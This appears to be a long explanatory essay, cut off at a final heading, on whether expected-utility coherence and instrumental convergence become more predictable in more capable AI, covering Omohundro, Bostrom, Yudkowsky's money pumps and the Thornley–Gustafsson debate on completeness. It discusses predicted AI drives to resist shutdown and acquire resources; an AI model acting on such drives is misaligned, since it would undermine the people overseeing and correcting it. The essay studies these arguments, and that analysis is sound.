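# Do coherence and power-seeking become more predictable as AI grows more capable?

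## What does it mean for a prediction to become more reliable as AI grows more capable?

Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often have to reason about systems that do not exist yet, without knowing their design or aims. Some still predict that an advanced AI will choose as if it were maximising expected utility, a measure from economics that weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They also predict that it will acquire resources and resist shutdown. They argue that both predictions become more reliable as AI grows more capable, meaning better at achieving results across many tasks.

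That addition is counterintuitive because we would expect a system smarter than its makers to be harder to predict, and in one respect it is.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

IBM's programmers could not foresee every move of Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov. If they could, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. They did know that it would steer the board towards winning positions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online AI reference work largely written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, generalises this case. As observers come to think an agent more skilled, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead.

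A thought experiment in the same entry shows that predicting the result of a game is different from predicting its moves. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's move forecasts are identical for the two players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to do far better. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that it found something stronger than the spectator's favourite, while the same move from RandomBlue looks like a blunder. The spectator's confidence in Deep Blue therefore comes from knowing that the program selects moves for their effect on the result, not from the move forecasts.

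The pattern fails in very simple games. In noughts and crosses, for example, a person can already know the best move, so a better player can't surprise them.

Deep Blue's programmers also had the advantage of knowing what the program was for, which observers of a future AI may lack. Arbital replies that people can recognise good design without knowing its purpose. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that the cables moved energy efficiently, and could infer an intelligent designer, without knowing what the energy was for. The two predictions about advanced AI are similar, because their defenders expect them to hold for almost any goal the system turns out to have.

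### The model from thermodynamics

Physics has the clearest case of a prediction that sharpens with scale, and defenders of the AI claim sometimes appeal to it. Take a gas of *N* independent particles at a fixed temperature. Each particle's energy varies around an average ε with a typical spread σ. The average total energy is *N*ε. The spread of the total grows more slowly, as σ√*N*, because independent variations partly cancel. As a share of the total, the fluctuation is therefore

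σ√*N* / *N*ε = (σ/ε) × 1/√*N*.

In a gas σ and ε are of similar size, so the share is roughly 1/√*N*. Teitel (2023), in *Problem Set 0*, asks physics students to do such a calculation after watching simulated gases of 8 and 1,024 particles. The rule gives fluctuations of about 35% for 8 particles, 10% for 100 and 3% for 1,024. For 10²² particles, roughly the number of molecules in half a litre of air, it gives one part in 10¹¹. The University of Edinburgh's *Statistical Physics* lecture notes use an example with 10²⁴ particles, where the fluctuations are one part in 10¹², too small for any experiment to detect.

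The University of Cambridge's *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics* explains that physicists call the case where the number of particles, *N*, grows without bound the thermodynamic limit. A limit is the value a quantity approaches as some parameter keeps growing. No real gas has infinitely many particles, but half a litre of air has enough that the difference has no practical effect.

The second law of thermodynamics behaves in a similar way. Under this law the entropy of an isolated system, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit its overall state, tends to increase. Sevick, Prabhakar and colleagues (2007), in *Fluctuation Theorems*, review a result by Denis Evans and Debra Searles that puts numbers on "tends to". Let *A* be the energy that a process dissipates, in suitable dimensionless units. Then

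probability of *A* / probability of −*A* = e^*A*.

When *A* is 1, the forward process is only about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and a very small engine will sometimes run backwards. When *A* is 10 the ratio is about 22,000, and when *A* is 100 it exceeds 10⁴³. Dissipation grows with the size of the system and the length of observation, so reversals become rare and, for everyday objects, effectively impossible. Physicists who work on very small devices have to allow for reversals when they state the second law. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) uses a version that permits brief falls in entropy as long as entropy grows on average.

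Sevick and colleagues note that average dissipation is never negative, whatever the size of the system. Size does affect how far a single run can stray from the average. This distinction matters for AI because a forecast may concern the average across many systems or the behavior of one system. Good evidence for a forecast about the average can still leave the behavior of a single system very uncertain.

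### What a claim of this kind needs

The gas has four things that any claim of growing reliability needs.

1. A parameter that grows. For the gas it is the number of particles, which has an agreed definition and which physicists can estimate well.
2. A quantity that converges, and a value for it to converge on. For the gas the relative fluctuation converges on zero. If nobody names the quantity beforehand, almost any later behaviour can pass as confirmation.
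3. A rate, or at least a trend. Under the 1/√*N* rule, a tenfold cut in fluctuation takes a hundred times as many particles. A bare trend gives the direction of change and leaves open how large the system must be before the prediction is any use.
4. A mechanism that connects the parameter to the quantity. In the gas, independent variations cancel.

Knowing the mechanism also lets us anticipate where the trend is likely to fail. According to the Edinburgh notes, the argument for vanishing fluctuations breaks down at phase transitions, such as when a material becomes magnetic. The particles are then no longer nearly independent, so large fluctuations can appear even in a large system. A physicist who had only observed the trend would not know to expect this.

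People disagree about whether AI capability resembles particle number closely enough for the comparison to hold, but the four requirements apply to the AI claim either way.

### Expected-utility structure

An agent prefers one option to another if it is disposed to choose the first over the second. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by probability.

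Suppose an agent values a week by the sea at 10, a day in town at 6 and staying at home at 0. It can have the day in town for certain, or toss a coin to decide between the sea and home. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so the agent takes the day in town. If the chance of the sea rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility rises to 7 and the agent takes the gamble instead.

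Prediction uses this reasoning in reverse. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's inner workings, but sees that it becomes indifferent when the chance of the sea is 60%, can place the day in town at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The observer can then forecast a choice the agent has never faced. If the agent must choose between a 50% chance of town (worth 3) and a 25% chance of the sea (worth 2.5), with home as the alternative in both cases, it should choose the chance of town. The forecast can succeed even if the agent calculates nothing, which is why writers on the subject use the phrase "as if".

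Expected-utility structure is a prediction about how an agent's choices fit together, which is called coherence. We can't infer from coherence alone whether an AI will like any particular thing, such as the sea.

Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out the argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at a high level, will behave in this way. The argument is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose things it values without gaining anything, and that the processes that produce advanced AI will tend to remove such losses.

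### Instrumental convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only final goal is to win chess games. If the robot can foresee that it won't play any more games once somebody switches it off, it has a reason to stay switched on, even though no programmer gave it any concern for its own survival.

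The same reasoning works for a robot that proves theorems or earns money. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. The If Anyone Builds It page *Instrumental Convergence*, a companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such agents to drivers. A forecaster can predict that almost all drivers will need to refuel at some point without knowing their destinations.

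### Where the two ideas came from

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro asked whether a system's behaviour would still be predictable after many generations of self-improvement. He answered that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work in economics, the source of modern expected-utility theory.

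In a talk that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) contrasted this process with evolution. He described a bird that flew at its own reflection in a car bumper for a month. Natural selection had not prepared the bird for shiny bumpers, because selection removes only the mistakes that animals actually make. A self-improving system, he argued, can search for its weaknesses before anything exposes them. In his 2008 conference talk, he argued that such a system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities if the drawbacks are not too great, and that the limit of this process is the rational agent of economics textbooks.

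In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) then derived instrumental goals from this picture of the rational agent. He listed protecting oneself and acquiring resources among the tendencies to expect in advanced AI of any design. He called them "drives" because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave instrumental convergence its name and its best-known statement, began *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This seems to make a superintelligent system impossible to forecast, and he offered instrumental convergence as a partial remedy. The thesis covers only agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", by which he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Bostrom held that this way of predicting becomes more useful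 as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. He did not extend the claim to particular actions, since a superintelligence might pursue resources in ways that no human has thought of.

### How far the original statements meet the four requirements

In Bostrom's version, convergence increases with intelligence because more intelligent agents are better at recognising instrumental reasons. The quantity that converges is presumably the likelihood that an agent recognises and pursues the shared instrumental goals. Bostrom describes a trend in this likelihood but doesn't say how fast it changes.

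Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* formulates the claim about expected-utility structure more carefully than Omohundro's talks do. Optimisation here means any process that keeps better-scoring behaviour and removes worse, such as training or a system's revision of itself. With enough optimisation, people should no longer be able to predict any specific, large departure from coherence, because the system could detect and remove any that they can easily foresee. This is a weaker claim than perfect coherence, which the entry says would take too much computation. The entry doesn't specify how quickly predictable departures disappear as optimisation increases. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) finds support only for a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, which could be strong or barely noticeable.

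It is also unclear whether the growing parameter is capability. Arbital says developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and preventing it from revising itself. Such a system could be highly capable and still predictably incoherent. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a narrower parameter, predicting that AI systems will look more goal-oriented as they get better at long, complex tasks. Intelligence, optimisation pressure and skill at long tasks may well rise together in practice, but a measurement of one is not automatically evidence about the others.

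### Two separate claims

Expected-utility structure and instrumental convergence can each occur without the other. An agent that valued only its own immediate shutdown could have coherent preferences but no reason to resist the off switch. A person who prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Madrid and Madrid to Paris fits no utility function over cities, but would still find money useful.

In his paper, Bostrom partly separates coherence from instrumental convergence. He notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs can be led to accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. But he denies that this gives agents a strong general reason to remove every incoherence, because an agent that expects no such bets, or refuses to gamble, loses little. He still defends instrumental convergence.

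Most other arguments for instrumental convergence do rely on expected utility. Omohundro's argument for self-preservation, for example, assumes an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility and assigns the lowest value to futures in which it is switched off. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many arguments from "this would help the agent reach its goals" to "the agent will pursue this" assume that expected-utility maximisation, or something like it, describes artificial agents well. If that assumption is false, instrumental convergence needs support from other arguments.

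## Why would optimisation remove incoherent behaviour?

In Arbital's entry on strongly optimised systems, Yudkowsky argues that such systems will show no large, foreseeable incoherence. His reasoning is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up resources for nothing, in a way that an outsider can see, and that optimisation removes waste that is easy to detect.

### Two agents that pay for nothing

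Yudkowsky's first agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a taxi to a city it prefers to the one it is in. Starting from Berkeley, it takes three rides, spends $150 and ends up back in Berkeley, where it may then repeat the trip. A series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts each trade but ends up worse off overall, is called a money pump.

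The example assumes that the agent values money consistently, even though its preferences about cities are circular. The agent ends up with more money by staying put than by taking the trip, so the trip is a dominated strategy, a plan that does worse than another available plan in at least one case and better in none.

The second example uses a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, which involves two pairs of gambles:

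- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 10% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 9% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A from the first pair and 2B from the second. No utility function over the prizes allows both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of *v*. Choosing 1A means 1 > 0.9*v*. Choosing 2B means 0.09*v* > 0.1, so 0.9*v* > 1.

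Yudkowsky shows how this inconsistency can lose the agent money. A switch determines whether the agent will receive gamble 2A or 2B, and it starts at A. Two ten-sided dice, rolled one after the other, give the tens and units digits of a number from 00 to 99. Gamble 2A pays out on 90 to 99, and 2B on 91 to 99. The agent prefers 2B, so before the roll it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the first die shows a 9, the agent will get a certain $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. This is the same choice as the first pair of gambles, where the agent prefers A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

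If the first die shows a 9, the agent has spent two cents to leave the switch where it started. If the die shows any other digit, the agent has spent one cent and wins nothing wherever the switch is set. A 9 comes up one time in ten, so the agent spends 1.1 cents on average. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper in every case.

Yudkowsky thinks the two examples illustrate a general link between incoherence and loss. Coherence theorems are supposed to establish this link, but philosophers dispute whether they do.

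### What observers can foresee

An agent can stop taking circular taxi rides just by noticing that it has lost $150, without a theory of rationality. A training process that scores the agent on its remaining money can also remove the behaviour without such a theory.

Yudkowsky uses an example from probability theory to explain why perfect coherence would take too much computation. Two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Suppose A is a difficult theorem and B is a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it. An agent might answer 30% when asked how likely A is to be true, but 40% when asked about A and B together, because the question makes it notice that B offers a way to prove A. To avoid every such mistake, the agent would have to think of every useful lemma beforehand.

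He therefore limits his conclusion to large mistakes that people can foresee. People have limited computing power too, and a mistake large enough for them to care about probably hurts the system's performance enough for the system to remove it.

A system can meet this standard and still have many incoherences. Suppose that 1,000 possible incoherences each have a 1% chance of surviving optimisation. A prediction that a particular one will survive would be wrong 99% of the time, yet the system would have about ten. A forecaster who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should therefore not predict specific blunders, but can't conclude that there will be none. Treating the agent as coherent requires a further assumption, and Yudkowsky notes that the argument could fail there.

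He also considers a stronger claim, that advanced agents will strictly obey some standard of rationality suited to limited computing power. He finds this plausible but admits that the standard is largely missing. Logical induction is a partial candidate for beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes it as a method that assigns prices to unproved mathematical statements as if they were shares. Its defining condition is that no trader with bounded risk and a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profit from those prices. Like Yudkowsky's claim, this condition rules out only exploitation that someone can compute efficiently. Logical induction covers beliefs about mathematics but not preferences between outcomes.

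### Where the pressure could come from

Coherence arguments describe incentives, which can change a system only if something responds to them (Grace, 2021, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*).

Training is one process that could remove incoherent behaviour. *Agency and Coherence*, a forum post, quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which an agent gives up five apples for something that it swaps for two oranges, then trades the oranges for four apples. If training penalises the loss of the apple, it adjusts the agent's separate habits until they are consistent with each other, and no part of the agent has to check them all against a utility function.

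Training penalises incoherent behaviour only when it causes a loss during training that lowers the score. Bales notes that a system might therefore approximate expected-utility maximisation mainly in situations that resemble its training. According to the forum post, most models train alone, where it is only by chance that they meet situations that exploit their inconsistencies. Competition with coherent rivals would add to the pressure to become coherent, because those rivals would look for inconsistencies to exploit.

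Training can also reward speed at the expense of coherence. A commenter on the post compares an agent that takes one unit of time per step and never slips with an agent that takes 0.99 units but slips on 1% of steps. If a single slip loses the race, the faster agent will probably win any race of up to 68 steps, because its chance of avoiding a slip is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 0.505, and falls just below one half at 69 steps. The slips are random errors, which can occur even in an agent with coherent preferences, but the calculation does suggest that carelessness is a greater disadvantage on long tasks than on short ones.

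Developers also push systems towards coherence, since they don't want to pay for circular taxi rides. But they want a system that serves their own preferences. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent and value red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner still has a reason to change it. Developers' choices therefore push a system towards coherence only to the extent that their own preferences are coherent.

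The third possibility, from Omohundro, is that the AI revises itself. According to AI Impacts, this requires that the system can detect the incoherence and change its own preferences. The likely loss must also be large enough to make the problem a priority, and that loss must motivate the system to become coherent. The last condition can fail, because an agent like the taxi agent, which approved of every ride, might conclude that it spent the $150 well.

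Bales identifies a drawback that arises when an AI designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it removes this cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, even though the original AI prefers C.

### When removal pays

A simple rule covers all three routes. Removing an incoherence pays when

loss per occurrence × number of occurrences > cost of the fix.

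Suppose that a fix costs $1,000. The frequencies below are invented, but the losses come from Yudkowsky's examples.

| Incoherence | Average loss | How often it occurs | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi circle | $150 | Once a day | 7 days |
| Allais switch | 1.1 cents | Once a day | About 249 years |
| Allais switch | 1.1 cents | A million times a day | Just over 2 hours |

The last two rows describe the same flaw in equally capable systems. A developer running many copies of a model has far more reason to fix the flaw than the owner of a single copy. Greater capability could also increase the pressure to fix it, either because the system controls more money or because it finds its own flaws more easily.

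The rule leaves out what else the same effort could achieve. Bales gives the example of an AI that other traders can beat because they understand the stock market better. Improving its financial reasoning might save more money than making its preferences coherent. As Bostrom argued, an agent loses little from incoherent preferences if nobody exploits them. Bales adds that an outsider can run a money pump only if they know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them and have something suitable to trade. A determined outsider could instead defraud the AI by lying to it, which coherent preferences would do little to prevent.

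Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to money pumps would probably outweigh the benefits. This is compatible with a weaker prediction that optimisation will push AI closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially where the left side of the rule is large because the AI meets the situation often and exploitation is a serious risk.

### The exceptions Yudkowsky allows

Some incoherences may do no damage, so optimisation would not select against them. People might be able to predict them, but nobody could use them to make the agent do worse by its own standards.

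A development process might also produce a very capable agent while overlooking some harmful incoherence. The incoherence would last only if the agent tolerated it too, since otherwise the agent would revise itself. More generally, Yudkowsky expects that some possible mind designs are exceptions to the argument.

There may also be a better theory of decision that conflicts with expected utility. Yudkowsky thinks humans haven't been around long enough to rule this out. He adds that an observer could use this possibility to predict a specific incoherence only if they knew the better theory, and only if agents following it would take something like the circular taxi ride.

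The remaining exception is the brute-force system described earlier, which runs fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and can't revise itself. The argument depends on such systems being rare among powerful AIs. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, give two reasons to expect this, either of which would be enough: the practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably optimise itself afterwards. They think self-optimisation would be harder for developers to prevent.

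In a later online discussion, a commenter reported that Yudkowsky gave this premise a probability of 75%. The entry's text doesn't include that figure, but it begins with the words "The probability that", so the figure may have been a vote he registered on the original site. If the figure is right, there is a 25% chance that the argument doesn't apply to a given powerful agent.

It is also unclear what the probability refers to. A commenter on Arbital's copy of the entry was unsure whether "general" optimisation meant improvement in many respects or pressure to become a general optimiser. The difference matters for the brute-force exception. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, is highly optimised for that one job. A system built from such algorithms could count as highly optimised or hardly optimised, depending on the definition.

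Yudkowsky's advice reflects these doubts. He says developers shouldn't rely on a system becoming coherent to keep it safe unless they have other safeguards.

### The objection from humans and animals

Humans are highly capable but visibly incoherent, and some critics infer from this that capability and coherence come from different kinds of effort. A person who wants to be effective might earn money, befriend influential people and learn useful skills, which mostly requires knowledge of the world. Making their aims consistent mostly requires self-knowledge, and they might spend months reflecting on what they have really wanted over the years while achieving little else. People have limited time to divide between the two.

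DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, extends the objection to animals. Strong coherence means behaving as if maximising a single fixed utility function over states of the world, and DragonGod argues that no human or other animal does this. Evolution selected mammals for reproductive success, for example, but they seem to value play and friendship for their own sake. DragonGod prefers shard theory, the view that values are influences on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. DragonGod also calls for demonstrations that AI systems become more coherent as they scale up, which researchers have since looked for in language models.

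Greater intelligence might even make coherence harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. A circular preference could appear in any of 120 sets of three when there are 10 options, and in any of 161,700 when there are 100. An agent that scored every option would avoid all such circles, but only if it could keep each option's score the same in every context.

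Institutions also succeed despite incoherence. Suppose a company board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, yet the board's majority votes form a cycle. Bales observes that many companies keep majority voting in a highly competitive commercial environment, presumably because the incoherence does them little harm or the voting brings other benefits.

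The best reply is that Yudkowsky's argument never required strong coherence. A commenter on DragonGod's essay suggests that agents will tend to fix the inconsistencies they notice in matters they care about, without becoming utility maximisers in every respect. This fits human behaviour fairly well. For example, people who answer the Allais questions inconsistently still won't keep taking taxis in a circle.

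Humans also find their incoherence unusually hard to repair, because they can't edit their own brains. Grace accepts that the pressure towards coherence has been too weak to make humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. But she notes that its strength depends on the means available for reform, and that computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

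This reply defends the prediction about large, foreseeable waste, but not the idea that an AI has one fixed utility function in every context. Capability is still a poor guide to how much incoherence remains, because two equally capable systems could differ greatly if one were easier to fix or lost more from its mistakes.

Strong coherence could still develop in other ways. ricraz, another forum writer, criticises shard theory's supporters for neglecting how simple habits of judgement can combine into an agent with broader goals. In humans, an ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into a systematic utilitarian outlook, though most people who care about others never take it that far, including many clever enough to do so.

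## Must an agent that avoids waste maximise expected utility?

The taxi and Allais examples can't show that every agent whose choices fit no utility function will pay money and get nothing in return. Writers on AI usually support this general claim by citing theorems from economics and statistics, and how well the theorems support it depends on what they assume.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known theorem comes from von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. It has four conditions, or axioms:

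1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative is the same in both cases.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

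The usual Allais choices violate independence, because gamble 2A amounts to a 10% chance of playing 1A, and 2B to a 10% chance of playing 1B. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a philosophical defence of the four axioms, gives an example that violates continuity. Someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

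Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function *u* represents its preferences. This means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y if and only if

Σ p_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) × u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X, and the sums run over all outcomes. Trades, losses and exploitation appear nowhere in the axioms or the result.

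The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem without assuming known probabilities. He started from preferences between actions with uncertain results, and derived both a utility function and the agent's probabilities from them. This theorem doesn't involve losses either.

The Dutch-book theorems do involve probabilities. They show that a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent that bets according to its beliefs exactly when those beliefs break the rules of probability. Suppose an agent thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that a dry day is also 60% likely. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. But an agent whose beliefs follow the rules of probability could still have circular preferences between cities, because these theorems place no conditions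 on what it wants.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the AI argument needs. Suppose a doctor must treat a patient who has one of two diseases. Drug 1 is worth 10 against the first disease and 0 against the second, drug 2 is the reverse, and drug 3 is worth 4 against either. Tossing a coin between drugs 1 and 2 is worth 5 on average against each disease, so always choosing drug 3 is dominated. Drug 3 also never maximises expected utility, because the better of the other two is worth at least 5 on average, whatever the probabilities of the diseases.

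If drug 3 were worth 6, no policy would beat it against both diseases, and it would maximise expected utility whenever the first disease had a probability between 40% and 60%. Wald's theorem generalises this connection. In the simplest, finite case, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities.

The example assumes that the doctor has put every result on a single numerical scale. Anyone who can do that already has complete preferences over the results.

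| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | Avoiding dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | The four axioms and known probabilities | A utility function represents the agent's preferences | Absent |
| Savage | Similar axioms, without known probabilities | A utility function and probabilities together represent them | Absent |
| Dutch books | The agent bets according to its beliefs | Its beliefs obey the rules of probability | A premise |
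| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | The policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A premise |

### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, searched these theorems and several others for a proof that any agent whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation. He found none, and argued that AI safety writers had been mistakenly assuming that such a proof exists for about fifteen years.

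Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which set out to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of vulnerabilities. He argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they formed a full ranking. *Money pumping*, an earlier forum post, explicitly assumes completeness and continuity before discussing how to exploit an agent.

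Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. One proposed defining a coherence theorem as any result showing that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property, which would include all the theorems in the table. The commenter compared Thornley's title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions sometimes fail.

This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't repair the argument about AI. Thornley replies that people can use the name however they like, but the argument still needs a theorem showing that an agent that avoids waste must maximise expected utility. If completeness is one of the assumptions, someone has to explain why an advanced AI would satisfy it.

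### Trading A for B, and B for A-minus

Completeness requires that an agent facing two options either prefer one or be indifferent. Thornley argues that this requirement is not trivial, even though the agent has to do something, because an agent can lack a preference in two different ways, which a small bonus distinguishes.

Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

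Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between A-minus and B. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give A and B the same number, since the agent prefers neither. It would have to give A-minus and B the same number for the same reason. A and A-minus would then have the same number, although the agent prefers A.

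Suppose the agent owns A. A trader offers to swap it for B and then, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A-minus. The agent's preferences allow each swap. If it makes both, it ends up with the egg but a dollar less than if it had refused the first swap.

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, so it refuses to swap B for A-minus, which is worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B. The agent can end up only with A or B, and it considers neither worse than the other.

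The rule requires memory, since the second choice depends on an option that is no longer available. An agent that saw only B and A-minus might choose either. One commenter pointed out that memory uses resources, and that a fair comparison with expected utility should count them.

The rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down also requires foresight. Suppose the agent turns down A because it expects a choice between A-minus and A-plus (an egg with a dollar added), but the real choice is between A-minus and something worse. The rule now forbids both options. An agent that knows what is coming avoids this situation because it gives up A only if some later option is no worse than A, and the rule allows that option. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it also can't prefer a forbidden option to the allowed one. Forbidden options are worse than A, so anything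 worse than a forbidden option is also worse than A.

Complete preferences wouldn't help the misinformed agent, as Thornley notes. An agent that ranked every option could make the same mistake about what was coming, and would then also end up with A-minus.

A commenter found a flaw in the original rule. Suppose an agent turns down $40 in favour of a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and loses. If it is then offered $39, it must refuse under the rule, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. Thornley accepted the correction and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

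Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments, arguing that the important question is whether an agent is dominated, not whether a utility function can represent it. He compared Thornley's case to a rock, which escapes domination only because it wants nothing. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, is incoherent and still isn't dominated. Thornley replied that the agent with A, A-minus and B could be as powerful as anyone likes. The example shows that completeness isn't logically necessary for avoiding waste, but it gives no evidence that powerful systems will have gaps in their preferences.

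### Gustafsson's money pump for completeness

The two swaps do not force the agent to lose anything, because it could refuse each one without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson accepts that this makes them a poor way to exploit anyone, and constructs a sequence meant to force the loss.

Gustafsson first argues that the agent shouldn't make even the first swap. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still obtain, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer keep A, so swapping B for A-minus isn't irrational. But making both swaps clearly is irrational, so at least one must be a mistake, and it has to be the first. Gustafsson derives a principle of precaution from this: an agent shouldn't give up X for a later choice in which it might rationally take a worse version of X and couldn't get anything it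 prefers to that worse version.

The agent owns the egg. He then makes it a series of offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

| Offer | What the agent gets by accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | The egg, minus $1 |
| 2 | The egg, minus $2 |
| 3 | The album |
| 4 | The album, minus $1 |
| Refuse all four | The egg, at no cost |

An agent with foresight reasons backwards, starting at offer 4. There it has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might take either. Refusing offer 3 thus risks getting a worse album, so under precaution the agent accepts offer 3 and takes the album. This means that at offer 2 it effectively chooses between the egg minus $2 and the album. It has a gap there too, so it might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1.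 So the agent accepts offer 1 and pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for nothing.

Thornley replies that an agent that follows his rule avoids the loss. If it has turned down the album at offer 3, it won't take the album minus $1 at offer 4, so refusing offer 3 carries no risk. If it has turned down the egg minus $1, it won't take the egg minus $2. The agent can therefore safely refuse the first two offers, and then either take the album or keep the egg.

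Gustafsson considers a policy much like this one, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to follow such a policy, but he sees no reason to think that it does. An agent at offer 4 has no preference between the two options, so he thinks it can abandon the plan without being irrational.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, we may learn little about AI from his argument. A forecaster needs to know whether advanced systems will follow the rule, and they might do so even if breaking it were rational. Training that penalised losses could produce the habit without any theory of sunk costs. Gustafsson doesn't claim that violating his axioms has bad practical effects, or that anyone is likely to meet his money pumps. He argues that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so a single possible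 situation is enough for him, whereas optimisation pressure depends on the losses that actually occur.

Cycles are harder to defend than gaps. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. It can accept A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, now, or wait for an offer of B and then an offer of C. It knows that it would swap A for C at the end, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B when offered. It is therefore choosing now between A-minus and B. If it prefers A-minus to B, as it will when A-minus is close enough to A, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. The agent loses even though it foresees its later choices, and to avoid the loss it would have to refuse C at the end despite preferring C to A. An agent with gaps can avoid loss without acting against its preferences, which is why Thornley's defence does not extend to cycles.

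Thornley notes that Gustafsson's other money pumps, for transitivity, independence and continuity, all assume completeness. Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as almost, but not quite, a money pump.

### Would an agent close its own gaps?

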